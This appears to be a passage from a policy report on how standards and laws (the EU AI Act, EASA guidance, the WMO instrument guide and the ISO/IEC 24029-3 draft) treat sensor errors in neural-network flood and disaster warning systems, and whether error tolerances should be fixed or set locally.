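Most of the AI Act doesn't apply to aircraft, but EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the plan for these rules, describes them as a response to the Act's requirements for high-risk AI. The 2026 amendment also obliges the Commission to take those requirements into account in future aviation rules on AI safety components.

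In aviation, fixed numerical limits apply to the aircraft's systems, not to the network itself. European certification guidance for large aeroplanes sets the acceptable probability of a failure by its severity: about one in 100,000 per flight hour for a major failure, one in 10 million for a hazardous one and one in a billion for a catastrophic one. The designer decides how to divide that risk among the parts, so a weak network may be acceptable if an independent system catches its mistakes.

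### Instruments, forecasts and warning agencies

Weather and water agencies have long had numerical limits on instrument error, such as USGS's limit for river levels. The WMO guide lists the required and achievable uncertainty for each quantity that a weather station measures. It also sorts stations into five classes by how well they are sited. For air temperature, siting in the worst class can add up to 5 °C of error, far more than the thermometer's own error. A tester could use these classes to choose a realistic bias for each station.

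WMO normally states its uncertainty limits as a range that should contain the true value 95 percent of the time, or about two standard deviations either way. A rain gauge with a stated uncertainty of 10 mm therefore has a standard deviation of about 5 mm. In the earlier flood example, this rain error scatters the forecast by 0.10 m and the river gauge's error scatters it by 0.045 m, for a combined standard deviation of 0.11 m. When the error-free forecast is 4.8 m, 0.2 m below the alarm threshold, the chance of a false alarm is 3 percent. A tester who mistakes the 10 mm for a standard deviation would calculate 16 percent.

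WMO requires major forecasting centres to verify their forecasts against observations and later estimates of the atmosphere, using standard scores. This works for both neural and physical models, and the scores include the effects of any instrument errors that occurred at the time. But verification can't show how a forecast would have changed if a particular gauge had failed. It may also hide the error from a biased gauge if it uses the same gauge as the forecast.

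In 2020, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology, worked with the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme to set up a focus group on AI for managing natural disasters. The group's technical reports on data, modelling and communications are useful as shared advice, but ITU focus group reports aren't standards, and no warning service has to follow them.

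National agencies' own test procedures can be more demanding than Article 15. ShakeAlert's replays and live trials come closer to testing the whole warning chain than anything the article specifies, although the replays left out the type of communications fault that caused the false alarm of December 2025.

The table compares the main texts on the points that matter most for sensor errors.

| Text | Mentions sensor error | Fixes a tolerance | Covers the whole warning chain | Requires checks after deployment |
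|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 draft | Yes, as an example | No | No, mainly the network | Yes, repeated tests |
| AI Act, for high-risk systems | Only as errors and faults in general | No | The AI system, but not explicitly the delivery of alerts | Yes, by the provider |
| EASA guidance | Yes, as noise in the inputs | Not for the network | Yes, through the aircraft's safety assessment | Yes |
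| WMO instrument guide | Yes, for each type of instrument | Yes | No, only the instrument | Yes, inspection and calibration |

A flood service could meet every requirement in the table without knowing how many warnings it would miss because of a faulty gauge. The rain gauge may meet WMO's limit, and the neural network may meet a threshold its developer chose, but neither result accounts for the alarm threshold or the data checks.

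The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect data on those systems' performance throughout their lifetime, and the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on how to plan this. On a river with one severe flood in ten years, the data will come mostly from ordinary days. Monitoring the gauges would reveal problems earlier, since drift and outages show up long before the next big flood.

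### Fixed limits or local ones

Supporters of fixed numerical limits can cite river gauges as a precedent. River authorities share a common limit for gauge accuracy, which makes readings from different places comparable. If operators choose their own thresholds for neural networks, one flood service might accept losing 2 percent of its warnings to sensor errors and another 30 percent. Both could claim to follow the same standard, and residents would have no way to tell the difference. Small agencies might also prefer a number from experts to working one out themselves.

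An operator also has an incentive to choose a threshold that its existing system can meet. The ISO/IEC draft helps by requiring the threshold to be chosen before the test. But it lets an organisation that set no threshold at the start base one on the network's measured performance during development, so a weak network could lead to a lenient threshold.

The argument against fixed limits is that rivers respond differently to the same amount of rain. Suppose a regulator decides that a 10 mm error in the rainfall may change the forecast by no more than 0.1 m. On the river in the earlier example, 10 mm of extra rain raises the level by 0.2 m. To meet the limit, the network would have to respond half as strongly as the river does. In a storm with 50 mm more rain than usual, its forecast would be 0.5 m too low. The rule would therefore cause missed floods, even though the network would appear safer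 by the regulator's measure.

A limit on missed events avoids that problem because it applies directly to the harm, but almost no service could show that it complies. On a river with one severe flood every ten years, showing a miss rate below 1 percent would take about 3,000 years. Pooling data from several rivers or adding simulated errors to records of past floods would shorten this, but each method requires its own assumptions.

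Setting any limit also involves a political choice. A town with one hospital on low ground may accept ten false alarms to avoid one missed flood, while a port that loses a day's work each time it closes may not. A local authority can take these differences into account when it sets the limit. Current standards and laws largely let the network's developer set it instead, which is harder to defend because the developer is not harmed by either missed floods or false alarms.

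A standard could instead fix the test and leave the pass mark to the authority responsible for the warnings. It might require every flood service to report how many past floods it would have missed, and how many extra false alarms it would have raised, under each of three faults: all its rain gauges reading 10 percent low at once, the nearest river gauge stuck at one reading for six hours, and that gauge sending no data. Ten percent is the top of WMO's typical range for the rain that gauges miss because of wind. A river authority could then compare competing systems on its own river under the same faults. Developers would probably tune their networks to the published faults, so the authority would also need to test some unannounced ones.
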